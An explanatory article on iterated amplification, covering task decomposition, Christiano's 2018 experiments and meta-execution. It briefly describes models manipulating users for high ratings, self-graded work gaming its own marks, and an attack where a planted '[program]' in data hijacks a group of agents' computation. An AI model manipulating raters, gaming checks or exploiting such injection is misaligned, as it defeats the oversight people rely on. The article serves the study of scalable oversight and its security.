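# Fixed and learned task decomposition in iterated amplification

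## What is iterated amplification, and who decides how a task is split?

Iterated amplification is a method for training an AI model on questions too hard for any person to answer or grade. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines their answers into an answer to the original. A new version of the model then learns to give the combined answer directly, and the cycle repeats with the improved model. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei published the first experiments with the method in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). It belongs to the field of scalable oversight, which *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) defines by the question of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system. The overseer is the person or system whose judgement supplies the training signal.

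### Tasks that nobody can demonstrate or judge

Training a model requires some measure of how well it is doing. A program can sometimes compute one, such as the score in a game of Go, and a person can sometimes provide one by labelling a photograph or rating how a robot drives. Christiano and colleagues wanted to address the remaining tasks, which they call "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or securing a large network of computers. No single person can do these tasks or take in enough of the situation to tell whether an AI has done them well.

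Christiano and colleagues give the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system. Trainers could teach a model to copy what human judges would say, but those judgments may be far from the best available. They could train it on how transit systems turn out in the long run, but each new data point would take ten years to arrive. Or they could train it to increase something measurable that usually accompanies a good outcome, such as users' reported satisfaction. The researchers warn that a model trained hard enough on such a measure may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

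Iterated amplification works only if people can do two things, both stated in OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018). Given a piece of a task, a person must be able to name the smaller pieces that make it up, and must be able to do the smallest pieces unaided. For example, someone who could never secure a whole network can still split the job into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and ways the two might interact, and can say whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. Nobody knows yet how many real tasks meet both conditions, and *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) still lists which tasks split usefully as an open problem.

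### One round, with the transit designs

In the 2018 paper's notation, H is the person (or program) that splits the task, and X is the model that answers questions. Amplify^H(X) is a team of one H and several copies of X that H can call on.

1. H receives the question Q, "Which of these two designs is better?"
2. H puts a subquestion to a copy of X, for instance "Which design would be more useful?", and reads the answer.
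3. H puts further subquestions to other copies of X, asking for a comparison of total cost and for a search for risks in each design.
4. H weighs the answers and writes a verdict, A.
5. X trains on the pair (Q, A), so that next time it can go from the question to the verdict in a single step, with no H and no subquestions.

Steps 1 to 4 are amplification, and step 5 is distillation. The decomposition is the choice of subquestions and the way H combines the answers. Combining them requires much of the judgement, because H has to decide how to compare different kinds of benefit and what sorts of risk a city should accept.

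In other rounds, the subquestions are themselves split. Usefulness splits into which groups of riders each design would serve badly, how many people it could carry and how often it would be out of service. Cost splits into construction, maintenance, disruption and how to weigh money now against money later, which leads to questions about interest rates on debt. Nobody lays out this whole tree during training. Each round goes down one level, and X answers the subquestions there with the abilities it already has, without splitting them further.

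At the start, X answers at random, so its subanswers are useless and H can answer only the questions that a person can answer alone. X learns to copy those answers. H can then leave the easy parts to X and answer slightly harder questions, which X learns in turn. As this repeats, X is always trained to match a team of H and X that is slightly better than X alone. Christiano and colleagues argue that if ten copies working together do even 10% better than one copy, that is already a usable training signal, however inefficient the collaboration.

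Small improvements compound over repeated rounds. Suppose that distillation lost nothing and that H always asked three subquestions. After one round, X would match one person. After two, it would match a team of four, because H would have three helpers that are each as good as a person. X would match 13 people after three rounds and 29,524 after ten, yet each training question would never need more than one person and three calls to X. Real distillation does lose something, and Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, point out that a model cannot always compress a large tree into a single step. For example, a small neural network cannot learn to multiply large integers in one step, even from correct answers.

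Christiano calls the ideal end point of this process HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". H answers a question by consulting copies of H, each of whom can consult further copies, without end. In the notation above, HCH is the system that amplification leaves unchanged, so HCH = Amplify^H(HCH). Nobody could run HCH, but Christiano proposed it in 2016 as the most precise definition he had of what a person would conclude after ideal reflection. He acknowledged at the time that it had many problems. HCH is a reference point for the question of who splits a task, because in HCH a person makes the split at every level.

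Christiano and colleagues expect that X, once trained, will not contain HCH's tree and may reach its answers in a quite different way. The decomposition therefore affects X only through the answers that X learns from.

Whoever decides how to split the task still has a great deal of influence, because nothing else determines what the model learns to do. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, learns in a similar way: it searches ahead with the current model, then trains the model on what the search found. But no rule determines which transit design is better, as the rules of chess determine who has won. As Christiano and colleagues say, nobody would need a human decomposition if there were an outside measure of quality, and an AI could search for whatever predicted best. Without such a measure, the decomposition defines the task, and a good answer is whatever H's way of splitting and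 combining produces, including both facts and value judgements.

### Four possible decomposers

The decomposer is the person, program or model that splits a task into subtasks. The four main candidates differ a good deal in how much human work they need as training goes on.

The simplest is a program that people write in advance. This gives a fixed decomposition, in which training changes X but never the rule for splitting. Christiano and colleagues used hand-written programs as H in their 2018 experiments, on five toy problems such as finding the shortest path through a graph. Once the program exists, people have nothing more to do if they foresaw every kind of question, which is unlikely outside toy problems. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, wrote programs that split science questions into explicit steps for a language model. They improved the results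 by finding the steps that failed and reworking them by hand, sometimes by splitting them further. People therefore have to work on such a program again whenever a new failure appears. For harder material it may be unclear how to begin. Evans and colleagues could not say what a decomposing program would look like for advanced mathematics problems in ordinary language, and a rule for comparing any two transit designs in any city hardly seems easier to write.

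A person working live can handle problems nobody foresaw. H reads the cost estimate, notices that it leaves out the depot, and asks about it. But every training question takes some of a person's time, for as long as training lasts, and the questions get harder as X gets better.

To reduce that burden, Christiano and colleagues use imitated decomposition, in which a second model, H′, learns to copy H. People decompose a sample of questions while the system records every subquestion and final answer. H′ learns to predict these choices, then replaces the person in Amplify^H′(X), which produces the answers that X learns from. The sample can be fairly small because H′ has to learn only how to split questions and combine answers, and X does the rest. But people have to keep supplying new examples, because H′ must predict how H would react to X's answers, which keep changing as X improves. The examples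 also have to be good, and Evans and colleagues doubt that the way people usually solve problems yields the most useful splits. They would first work out which splits help and then train experts to produce them.

The examples can also come from AI models. In *Trained Agentic Context Management*, Sandlund (2026) trained a small model to split up long documents using demonstrations generated by stronger models. People only chose the strategies, such as repeatedly halving a document and adding up the counts from each part. This method is related to iterated amplification but is not an instance of it, because the model still splits tasks when in use and is not distilled afterwards. Without the training, the models Sandlund tried mostly split tasks badly, sometimes handing a copy of themselves the exact question they had received.

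Human examples can also be just the starting point. Christiano and colleagues remark that a very capable X might take over finding useful subquestions, and Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, also allow for systems that learn to find subquestions and combine the answers. Decomposition is bootstrapped when the decomposer starts with human examples and then trains on choices the amplified team itself has made. People would then no longer need to write each example, though someone would presumably still want to check a few. In Christiano's meta-execution proposal, which takes this delegation a long way, many agents that each see only a small part of the problem work out what should happen next.

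The remaining case is a model trained for results, whose decomposition is reward-trained. In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) let a model decide when to hand a subtask to a fresh copy, how to word it and what to do with the reply. Reinforcement learning then strengthens the choices that score well. People must supply the score, but they give no examples of good splits. Gandhi and colleagues take the score from an exact check where one exists and from an AI judge where none does. This kind of training is already used outside the laboratory. Sandlund notes that the makers of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 used reinforcement learning to teach it to call on subordinate agents, and that OpenAI has trained multi-agent behaviour too.

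A program can often check the final result at the top of the tree, but the subtasks that a model creates below it have no reference answers. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) have the model write criteria for success before it delegates each subtask, then mark the work against them. They still use an outside verifier or AI judge to train the model to write the criteria. The same network writes the criteria and does the work, so if the final reward alone trained both, the marks could rise without the work improving.

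In the transit example, the top-level question was split because nobody has a score for the verdict "the second design is better". A reward-trained decomposer would therefore need people, or an amplified team that people trust, to grade increasingly difficult verdicts throughout training. This approach saves the work of demonstrating how to split questions but adds to the work of judging the answers.

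### Whether the decomposition stays human

Training never alters a fixed program, but it can greatly change how a learned decomposer splits tasks. Drift is the movement of a decomposer's choices away from those a human decomposer would make. Suppose H always includes a subquestion about which groups of riders each design would serve badly, but a trained decomposer gradually drops it because the answer seldom affects the score. Many people would object if they noticed. Now suppose the decomposer adds a subquestion about how each design would cope with a flooded tunnel, which no planner had considered, and the planners agree that it belongs there once they see it. Both changes count as drift, whether or not people would endorse them on reflection.

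It is an open question whether a decomposition still splits a task as a person would once training begins to improve it, and whether it matters if it doesn't. The argument for keeping the human way of splitting tasks is safety. If a person would take and approve of every step, a harmful answer can come only from a chain of steps that people would have approved. The argument against is performance. A rule for splitting questions the way people do is a form of human knowledge, and the AI researcher Richard Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that methods built on human knowledge end up well behind general methods that exploit more computation.

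## What was learned and what was fixed in the 2018 experiments?

In the experiments that Christiano and colleagues published in 2018, the rule for splitting tasks stayed fixed. One model, H′, learned to copy the rule, while another, X, learned to answer questions by whatever method gave the right answers. Training could therefore move X away from human methods without changing how tasks were split. As of July 2019, Evans and colleagues knew of no other paper that had implemented iterated amplification, and much of the later discussion starts from the 2018 paper.

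### Four processes at once

Each task begins with a context, which is a set of facts such as the list of edges in a graph, and X has to answer questions about it. H is a short program that the researchers wrote by hand for the task. Four processes run side by side throughout training:

1. H splits a sampled question, with X answering the subquestions. The system stores a transcript of the question, each subquestion and its answer, and H's final answer.
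2. H′ trains on these transcripts. Given the question and the answers so far, it learns to predict H's next move, which is either another subquestion or the final answer.
3. H′ takes H's place and works through a much larger number of questions, again with X answering the subquestions. The system records each question with its final answer.
4. X trains on those pairs.

H can also ask what Christiano and colleagues call primitive questions, such as "Is there an edge from x to y?". H immediately receives the true answer to these without consulting X, which is how facts about the context get into the training answers.

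Neither H nor H′ ever reads the whole context. The researchers had larger problems in mind, such as identifying the risks in a hundred-page design document, where a person might see how to split the question without reading every page. X reads the whole context, but it processes each context only once and then answers many questions about it, which made training about ten times faster.

H′ has to keep learning because X keeps changing. In the shortest-path task, for example, H must find the distance from x to y in a graph. If an edge joins them, H answers 1. Otherwise, H asks X for the first vertex on the path from x to y and checks that this vertex is next to x. If the check fails, H answers "?". If it succeeds, H asks X for the remaining distance and adds 1. Training starts on graphs with eight vertices and an average of two outgoing edges each, so a random suggestion from an untrained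 X passes the check only about a quarter of the time, and most early transcripts that reach the check end in "?". An H′ trained only on early transcripts would have seen few examples of what H does after a sensible suggestion, and it needs those examples once X improves.

### Thirteen steps through a permutation

The simplest of the tasks to follow by hand is permutation powering. A permutation σ is a reshuffling of a set of numbers, and σ^13(x) is where the number x ends up after thirteen applications of σ. H has one rule for even powers and one for odd powers:

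- σ^(2k)(x) = σ^k(σ^k(x))
- σ^(2k+1)(x) = σ(σ^k(σ^k(x)))

Its only primitive question is "What is σ(x)?". Suppose that σ reshuffles the numbers 1 to 8, sending 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 2, 2 to 7 and 7 back to 1, while 4, 6 and 8 form a separate loop. The question is σ^13(1). Since 13 is 2 × 6 + 1, H proceeds as follows:

1. It asks X for y = σ^6(1). The correct answer is 3.
2. It asks another copy of X for z = σ^6(y), which is now σ^6(3). The correct answer is 5.
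3. It looks up σ(z), which is σ(5), and returns 2.

X then trains on the question σ^13(1) with the answer 2.

At other times σ^6(1) is itself a training question. Since 6 is 2 × 3, H asks for σ^3(1), which is 2, and then for σ^3(2), which is 3. H can answer a question about σ^3 without X by looking up σ three times, which for σ^3(1) goes from 1 to 3, 3 to 5, and 5 to 2. So squares and cubes are the first powers that X can learn. The amplified team can then answer questions about powers 4 to 7, then 8 to 15, and so on up to 63.

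If the rule is applied recursively without X, it takes 13 lookups to find σ^13(1), as many as applying σ thirteen times. The same is true of every other power. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that none of their decompositions is efficient when run directly as a recursive program. The saving comes from distillation, after which X can answer a question about the thirteenth power in one step.

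H is easy to imitate here. The researchers wrote the exponents in binary, in which 13 is 1101, 6 is 110 and 3 is 11. H′ must learn to drop the last digit, copy X's first answer into the second question, and do one more lookup if the dropped digit was a 1. It doesn't need to learn what σ does to any particular number.

This rule does not catch X's mistakes. If X gives 7 for σ^6(1), H will ask for σ^6(7), receive 1 if X gets that question right, look up σ(1) and return 3. Errors also build up from level to level. If X is right on about 95% of sixth powers and its errors are independent, the team will be right on about 90% of thirteenth powers, because both subanswers have to be correct. Christiano and colleagues observed that the team was always slightly less accurate at one level than X was at the level below, and that X was always less accurate than the team it was copying. To keep training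 stable, they used an average of X's recent versions, instead of the latest one, to answer the subquestions.

### Five tasks and their cost

The researchers trained a separate X on each of five tasks. The two most complicated rules, for union find and shortest path, are simplified here.

| Task | Typical question | How H splits it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | What is σ^k(x)? | Apply half the power twice, with one more lookup if k is odd | 7,000 |
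| Sequential assignments | What is the value of x, given a list of definitions such as x := f(y, z)? | Look up the definition of x, ask for y and z, then look up f | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the tree that contains x? | Find a vertex on the way to the labelled one, then ask for the label of its tree | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y? | Find the first vertex on the path, ask for the distance from there, add 1 | 24,000 |
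| Wildcard search | What do the values of f add up to over all inputs that match `0**1**`? | Replace the first wildcard with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |

Some of these rules do not make a question smaller. To find the first vertex on a path, H asks X the same question. H then gets a second candidate, either by asking again or by picking a random neighbour of x. It rejects any candidate that is not next to x, and if both are, it uses X's distance estimates to choose between them. If a random neighbour is better than X's current suggestion, it can therefore replace it, and X then learns from the better one. The rule for finding routes is fixed, but X learns the routes themselves through trial and error, so nobody had to know them beforehand.

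The experiments compared amplification with supervised learning, which here meant training the same kind of model directly on correct answers. X did about as well with either method, though amplification needed at most modestly more training steps. Apart from the primitive questions, the amplified system never received a correct answer from outside. OpenAI described the goal as matching supervised learning with less information, not surpassing it.

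Supervised learning needed tens of millions of examples for these tasks. Amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H per task, which is hundreds or thousands of times fewer. X still trained on a vast number of questions and answers, but H′ and X generated them. If H were a person who spent five minutes on each decomposition, 24,000 of them would take 2,000 hours, or about one working year. Ten million complete answers at the same pace would take more than 400 working years, even if a person could answer the questions.

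Amplification used about twice as much computation per question. Producing one training answer took 3 to 10 calls each to X and H′. X then trained on that answer about ten times before the system discarded it, so generating the data took roughly as much computation as learning from it. The researchers generated the data on a parallel worker, and training took no longer in wall-clock time.

Both methods relied on a curriculum in which problems started at size 8 and grew a step whenever X could predict at least 85% of its training answers, until they reached size 64. The researchers also controlled the mix of questions. They chose the number of binary digits in the exponent k before choosing k itself, so that the small powers H needs as subquestions came up often. Only one question in five involved a power of 32 or above, compared with more than half if they had drawn k evenly from 2 to 63.

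Later theory suggests that training on easy questions does more than keep the subanswers accurate. In *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) studied a related task in which a transformer, the type of network that X is, must apply a chain of k permutations given in the input and k hidden ones. They proved that when a broad class of learning methods, a standard stand-in for the way neural networks train, is given only the longest chains, the data or computation it needs grows exponentially with k. When the training data also includes shorter chains, the requirement grows only polynomially. Amplification has to train X on the shorter questions anyway, because H will ask them. Some of its success on these tasks may therefore come from the range of questions, which the supervised model was also trained on, and not from the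 decomposition itself.

### What a hand-written H leaves untested

The most important limit is that no person split any of the tasks. OpenAI said at the time that using a human would introduce complications, and that it planned to do so later. Christiano and colleagues write that the experiments provide no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy decompositions that people would produce.

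Their figures for H′ also depend on how simple the rules were. Learning to drop a binary digit takes few examples, but learning how an experienced planner weighs disruption during construction against shorter journeys would surely take more. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need far more data and perhaps a high-quality language model (such models now exist) to play H′. They still expected learning to decompose to take much less training than learning the whole task, because decomposing with X's help is strictly easier than solving the problem without it. That is a reasonable argument for some saving, but it doesn't establish how much. H′ still has to learn the hard part of a question when that part is weighing the subanswers, as it may be in the transit example.

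The tasks were also uniform. Evans and colleagues point out that each model broke its problem into smaller instances of the same kind of problem, so a shortest-path question led to more shortest-path questions. A transit question, by contrast, leads to cost estimates, ridership forecasts and judgements about fairness, and a single X would have to handle all of them. For this reason, Evans and colleagues proposed training one model on many types of decomposition. They were not working on the project themselves and hoped others would take it up.

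The experiments relied on two other conditions that would not hold outside toy problems. First, H's primitive questions always returned true answers, whereas a planner who looks up the cost of a comparable tram line may find an outdated or wrong figure. Second, the researchers could specify a mix of training questions that already covered every subquestion H might ask. For transit design, someone would have to discover the subquestions and build a suitable mix around them.

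X learned by copying the team's answers. Christiano and colleagues suspect that in many important applications developers would instead use the team to learn a reward function, then train X to score well on it. The 2018 experiments did not try this.

### The rule, its copy and the procedure inside X

"The decomposition" could mean any of three things in these experiments, and training affected each of them differently.

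The rule H was fixed. X might answer well or badly, but H would still halve the exponent.

H′ learned by imitation, so training rewarded it for predicting what H would do, not for finding subquestions that worked better than H's. Any departure from H counted as an error, and because H was a program, the researchers could measure the error by running H on the same question. With a human H, it would be difficult to tell a mistake by H′ from ordinary disagreement between people, since two planners may split the transit question in different but sensible ways.

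X could learn any internal procedure, because it trained only on questions and final answers. Christiano and colleagues call the hierarchy "an artifact of training" and suggest that X may instead learn heuristics that treat the problem as a whole. In the permutation above, for example, the number 1 lies on a loop of five, so thirteen steps lead to the same place as three. A network that learned to detect loops could answer σ^13(1) without halving the exponent.

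They consider this freedom important. People can often divide a problem into parts, but solving the parts separately may be much less efficient than considering the problem whole. If X had to follow H's decomposition, it would be inefficient in the same way.

Christiano and colleagues did not report what procedure X learned. Later work on similar networks makes it unlikely that X went through the steps one at a time. The proof by Wang and colleagues includes a transformer design in which each layer doubles the length of the composed chain, so seven layers are enough for k = 64. X was about that deep, with six layers to read the context and three to answer questions.

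Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, looked inside language models that they had trained to follow sequences of 100 permutations. Some models combined neighbouring permutations into pairs, then combined the pairs, and so on. Others first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible results, and then found the correct result among the remaining half in a similar way. Li and colleagues found no evidence of step-by-step simulation in either group, even though they had trained the models to predict the arrangement after every permutation. In some cases, two models learned different methods when only the order of their training data differed. Both types were nearly perfect on sequences about as long as those in training, but the models that combined pairs were generally more accurate on longer ones.

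The pairing method looks much like H's halving rule, though no H taught it to those models. A resemblance between X's procedure and the human tree would therefore be weak evidence that X learned the tree from its training. The results on longer sequences are more worrying for anyone who wants to rely on X, because two versions of X could agree on every training question and still give different answers to harder ones.

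Too much freedom can also leave X unable to learn. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) supports Evans and colleagues' warning about multiplication. It reports that a transformer with standard fine-tuning failed at multi-digit multiplication. A second model reached perfect accuracy after starting with worked steps in its training data, which were gradually removed until it had to do the work internally. Amplification could do the same by showing X the transcripts at first and then removing them. But that would probably make X follow H's way of working more closely, and so give up some of the freedom that Christiano and colleagues wanted.

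A change in the decomposer has a different effect from a change inside X. If X answers σ^13(1) by finding loops instead of halving exponents, the right answer is still 2. But if H′ stops doing the extra lookup for odd powers, the team will answer 5, which is σ^12(1), and X will learn that answer as if it were correct. The mistake also spreads to σ^27, which is computed from two answers about σ^13. In the 2018 set-up, fresh transcripts from H would correct H′.

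The answering model, X, is designed to depart from the human's procedure, and the 2018 scheme depends on H′ to follow it. If a very capable X later took over finding subquestions or helped to weigh the answers, some of the decomposer's choices would come from a model whose own procedure nobody has specified. It is unknown whether those choices would stay close to the ones a person would make.

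## How does meta-execution break down the choice of what to do next?

Meta-execution is Christiano's proposal for having many copies of an agent decide together what to do next. The system starts from the question "What should happen next?", and the copies work out the answer by sending each other messages. Christiano calls the original agent A and the system built from its copies Meta(A). He had described the idea by October 2016, and hoped that Meta(A) would keep A's values while being more capable and harder to trick.

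Meta-execution is a form of amplification in which A does the work of both H and X. It involves no training. Distillation would follow as a separate step and supply a new A for the next round. A person at a keyboard can act as A, but Christiano assumes a digital agent that a computer can copy freely.

### Messages, pointers and four operations

Everything the agents read or write is a message, which consists of text and pointers to other messages or to agents. A pointer is a label, such as [left], for something the agent cannot see until it follows the label. "The list with first element [green] and remaining elements [purple]" is a complete message, even though it shows nothing of what the list contains. A list of a million numbers is a large tree of such messages, and so is a hundred-page document. An agent sees only a few messages at a time, and at first it sees only the one at the root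 of the tree. It can then do four things:

- look at another part of the tree by following a pointer
- spawn a new agent and receive a pointer to it
- send a message to an agent and see the reply
- finish its own work by composing a reply, which goes to whoever asked the question

Agents can pass a pointer along without looking at what it refers to. Christiano's *Universality and Security Amplification* argues that meta-execution can therefore potentially answer a question without any agent having to consider something as complex as the question itself. Working this way also prevents agents from using some skills that depend on seeing the whole of something at once.

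A budget keeps the process finite. The first agent receives an allowance, such as a billion operations, and uses one operation each time it looks at or sends a message. It must send part of its allowance with each question, and the recipient can return whatever it doesn't use. An agent with nothing left has to reply at once, though its reply may be a request for more. Since agents can hand over only what they have, the whole tree can never use more than the first agent's allowance. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, by Ought, a research organisation that studied how people can split up reasoning, points out that the result would be HCH if there were no limit on calls.

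The sender has to decide how much budget to hand over by guessing how hard a question is before anyone has worked on it. Ought's *Networks of Workspaces*, which describes a related design, leaves open how to handle budgets.

### Finding the smallest of four numbers

Suppose that an agent has to find the smallest of 8, 3, 9 and 5, and that no agent may compare more than two numbers. The numbers are stored in a small tree:

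- [list] is "the numbers in [left] and the numbers in [right]"
- [left] is "[a] and [b]", where [a] is "8" and [b] is "3"
- [right] is "[c] and [d]", where [c] is "9" and [d] is "5"

The first agent receives the question "What is the smallest number in [list]?" and a budget of 20 operations. Under Christiano's rule, only looking and sending count toward the budget, so spawning an agent and replying use none of it.

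| Step | What happens | Operations used | First agent's remaining budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first agent looks at [list] and sees the pointers [left] and [right] | 1 | 19 |
| 2 | It spawns a helper and asks for the smallest number in [left], handing over 5 operations | 1 | 13 |
| 3 | The helper looks at [left], [a] and [b], replies "[b]" and returns 2 operations | 3 | 15 |
| 4 | The first agent asks a second helper for the smallest number in [right], handing over 5 operations | 1 | 9 |
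| 5 | The second helper looks at [right], [c] and [d], replies "[d]" and returns 2 operations | 3 | 11 |
| 6 | The first agent looks at [b] and [d], and sees 3 and 5 | 2 | 9 |
| 7 | It replies "[b]" | 0 | 9 |

The whole computation takes 11 operations. A single agent that could compare all four numbers would need 7, one for each message in the tree. The first agent never sees the 8 or the 9. It could avoid seeing any numbers by asking a third helper which of [b] and [d] is smaller, but the total would then be 12.

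For longer lists whose length n is a power of two, the same method takes 4n − 5 operations, compared with 2n − 1 for an agent that could see everything, so the restriction less than doubles the number of operations. A billion operations would be enough for a list of 134 million numbers. If each number were thousands of digits long, it would also be a tree, and agents would have to break down the question of which of two numbers is smaller.

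Other tasks require many more operations. Christiano once sketched how agents might work out the meaning of a sentence. An agent considers every way of splitting the list of words in two, asks for the plausible meanings of each part, then asks which combinations make sense. If agents kept splitting the 20-word sentence under discussion in every possible way until they reached single words, they would ask for the meaning of a phrase 3^19 times, or about 1.2 billion, which already exceeds a limit of a billion operations. Most of this work is repetition, since the sentence contains only 210 different runs of consecutive words, and distillation would avoid much of it.

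### Why nothing is ever modified

As in the example, agents anywhere in Christiano's machine can build new messages out of old ones but can never alter an existing message. If an agent asks for a sorted version of [list], it receives a pointer to a new list, and [list] stays as it was.

The rule also covers agents. In Ought's example, @1 points to an agent that has not yet seen anything. Sending it a message produces a reply and a second pointer, @2, to the agent as it is after the exchange. Sending another message to @2 produces @3. Anyone with the pointers can still send messages to any of the three versions. Only software can do this, and Ought lists the fact that humans are not functional data structures as one of the design's problems.

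These saved versions are useful when a budget runs out. Suppose the first helper had received only two operations. It would have looked at [left] and [a], then had to reply that it needed one more. The first agent could send another operation to the later version of the helper, which remembers that [a] is 8, and the total would rise from 11 to 12. If the first agent suspected that the helper had become confused, it could ask the original version instead.

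Christiano's main argument for the rule is that agents would otherwise have to know what other agents expect of a message. Suppose that agents could change messages, and that the four numbers are in order of arrival. One agent sorts them to find the smallest. Another, asked which number arrived first, looks at the same list and answers 3, when the correct answer is 8. Both agents acted reasonably, but they had different expectations about what the list was for. Programmers settle such expectations separately for each program, but in meta-execution these expectations would have to be part of A from the start and suit every task that A's copies might invent.

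If nothing can change, an agent only has to answer the question it received accurately and helpfully, and doesn't need to know how others will use a message. The resulting system closely resembles the programming language Lisp, and Christiano could not find a comparably simple approach in any other model of computation. This is a good argument that immutability is simple, but it guarantees little about safety, because an agent that can't corrupt its neighbours' data can still send them a false answer.

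### Making the choice of method a question

In the example so far, the first agent received the user's question directly. Meta-execution adds what Christiano calls "a level of indirection". The first agent always receives the same question: what should an agent in state [state] do after receiving the input [input]? Here, [input] is the user's question about the four numbers, and [state] is whatever the system remembers from earlier.

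In the simplest case this adds two operations. A new first agent looks at [input], sees that somebody wants the smallest number in [list], and sends that question on with a budget of 20. When the answer comes back, it replies that the system should output the number [b] and leave its state unchanged.

The new first agent could also ask a helper what method would suit a list like this one. The helper might ask others how the list is arranged and how much work each method would take, then reply with a pointer, [method], to a description of the halving procedure. Later helpers would receive [method] along with their part of the list. In the 2018 experiments, a programmer decided to halve the exponent, whereas here agents decide to halve the list, and other agents could question that decision.

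Agents cannot keep delegating the choice of what to do next, because one of them has to act first. Each agent looks at the few messages in front of it and picks one of the four operations unaided. Meta-execution therefore replaces one large decision about how to split a task with many small ones, such as whether to follow a pointer or ask another agent about it, and A still makes all of them.

The purpose of the extra step is not obvious, even to people who have studied the scheme closely. Liam Donovan, who found meta-execution especially confusing, guessed that without the step the tree would begin with the specific question to be answered. He also suggested that the step might be there mainly for security. That seems plausible, because it gives the first agent the same trusted instructions every time and makes the user's words something to examine instead of instructions to follow. If the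 input were "Forget the numbers and delete the list", the first agent would be deciding how to respond to a strange request, which is safer than being ordered to delete the list.

However, the meta-level step adds little to what the machine can do, because an agent in ordinary amplification can already ask a helper how to split its question. Ought suggested that little would be lost by delaying this step in its own design.

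The last stage turns the reply into an action. The reply is free text with pointers, which a simple program can't interpret, so the program extracts the action through a series of narrower questions. The first is what string of characters the system should output, the second is what the first character of that string is, and the third is what number represents that character in ASCII. The program can find the number through questions with only two possible answers.

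The output here is the single character "3", whose code is 51. Suppose the program asks whether the number is zero and, if not, whether it is even, then repeats this with half the number, rounded down. Going through 51, 25, 12, 6, 3, 1 and 0 takes thirteen yes/no questions, seven about zero and six about evenness. If an agent answers anything other than "yes" or "no", the program asks again. After these questions, the program asks what state the system should end up in. The answer needs no parsing, because a state is itself a message.

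### What is fixed and what is left open

The programmer fixes the four operations, the message format, the rule against changing anything, the budget rule, the opening question and the questions that parse the answer. None of these contains information about lists, sentences or transit systems.

A is fixed as well, at least until a distilled model replaces it. Every agent in the tree is a copy of A, so they all begin with the same idea of what counts as an accurate and helpful answer, and a slight flaw in that idea would be present in every agent. People can check the programmer's part by reading a short piece of code, but they can check A's part only by watching what it chooses to do.

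Meta-execution lets agents use any strategy they can build from its operations. They may halve a list or go through it one item at a time, ask three helpers the same question and compare the replies, or invent a method that no person has used. Meta-execution is therefore a fixed decomposition only in a very limited sense. Its rules determine how agents may ask subquestions but not which ones come up, unlike a hand-written H for shortest paths, which determines the subquestions themselves.

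Whether A's small choices add up to good strategies on hard problems is an empirical question. In 2016, Christiano said the biggest uncertainty was whether meta-execution can work at all. His experiments with it in a programming project called dwimmer had left him more optimistic about its security but unsure whether it could usefully automate programming any time soon.

### A group that can run any program

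In 2018, Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. He gave $3,000 of it to an entrant who argued that meta-execution might protect each agent but still leave the group open to attack.

The argument starts from the premise that the framework is Turing complete, meaning that suitable agents with a large enough budget could carry out any computation that a computer can. One pointer could lead to the contents of the computer's memory and another to the position it is reading, and the agents would apply the program's rules one step at a time. A particular group of agents won't necessarily run any program it receives, but the entrant suspected that any group good enough to answer general questions would, because systems often become Turing complete by accident. In return-oriented programming, for example, an attacker adds no code to a program but can often make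 it compute anything just by controlling the order in which pieces of its existing code run.

Suppose somebody replaces the 3 in the list with "the number you get by carrying out the steps in [program]". The helper looks at [b] and asks a new agent what the steps produce. That agent carries out the first step and passes on the rest. Each agent accurately answers a reasonable question, and none of them reads anything that would mislead it. Yet whoever wrote [program] now controls what a large part of the group computes. This is harmless while the result is only a number in a list, but it could do a lot of harm if the result became part of the answer to "What should happen next?". The entrant did not think a limit on resources would solve the problem, and a harmful program may well be short.

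William Saunders added that developers might have to accept that the group can run any program, and hope that harmful inputs are hard to find or seldom work. But agents that each see only a fragment would then struggle to notice a harmful input, so limiting what each agent sees could make the group less secure, even though it protects the individual agents.

The helper can run a program without obeying its output, though. It could label the result as the output of a stranger's program, and later agents could treat it with suspicion. This would help if the label stayed attached through thousands of exchanges between agents who each see very little, which is where Saunders's point applies.

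Christiano's closest thing to a reply is in *Universality and Security Amplification*, which came before the objection. He accepted there that a group can fail to be corrigible (helpful to its user and open to correction) even if every member is. One danger is that patterns of behaviour spread through the group and come to pursue goals of their own. Christiano thought that people could probably deal with this by treating whole groups as the members of a larger group, which would break up a dangerous input before any one group received it, but he found the problem confusing and said the tools to analyse it were missing. His answer also assumes that each new layer is harder to attack than the last. If the larger group can also be led into running [program], the extra layer adds little protection.

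He had earlier suggested that agents could vary their behaviour at random, so that an attacker could not control exactly what any of them reads. That should work against an attack that depends on one precise phrase, but it is less useful here because a request to carry out some steps means the same thing in almost any wording.

In a note later added to his 2016 essay on security, Christiano wrote that he still found the basic approach plausible, but that it was now clear that "meta-execution on its own can't work".

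## What is lost when human judgement is split into small pieces?

Christiano wants each agent to see very little at a time because a complicated input might corrupt whoever reads it. For example, a clever argument could persuade a careful overseer to sabotage the work. He calls a sequence of messages an attack if it makes an agent stop cooperating with the person it is talking to. Cooperating includes being honest, volunteering useful information and following instructions.

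Adding more copies of the overseer doesn't solve this. If a copy turns destructive at random on one day in a million, a large group will rarely have two such copies at once, and the rest can limit the damage. But an argument that corrupts one copy will also corrupt the others that read it. Christiano therefore separates the problem of making the group reliable from security amplification, which means building a group that is harder to attack than any of its members.

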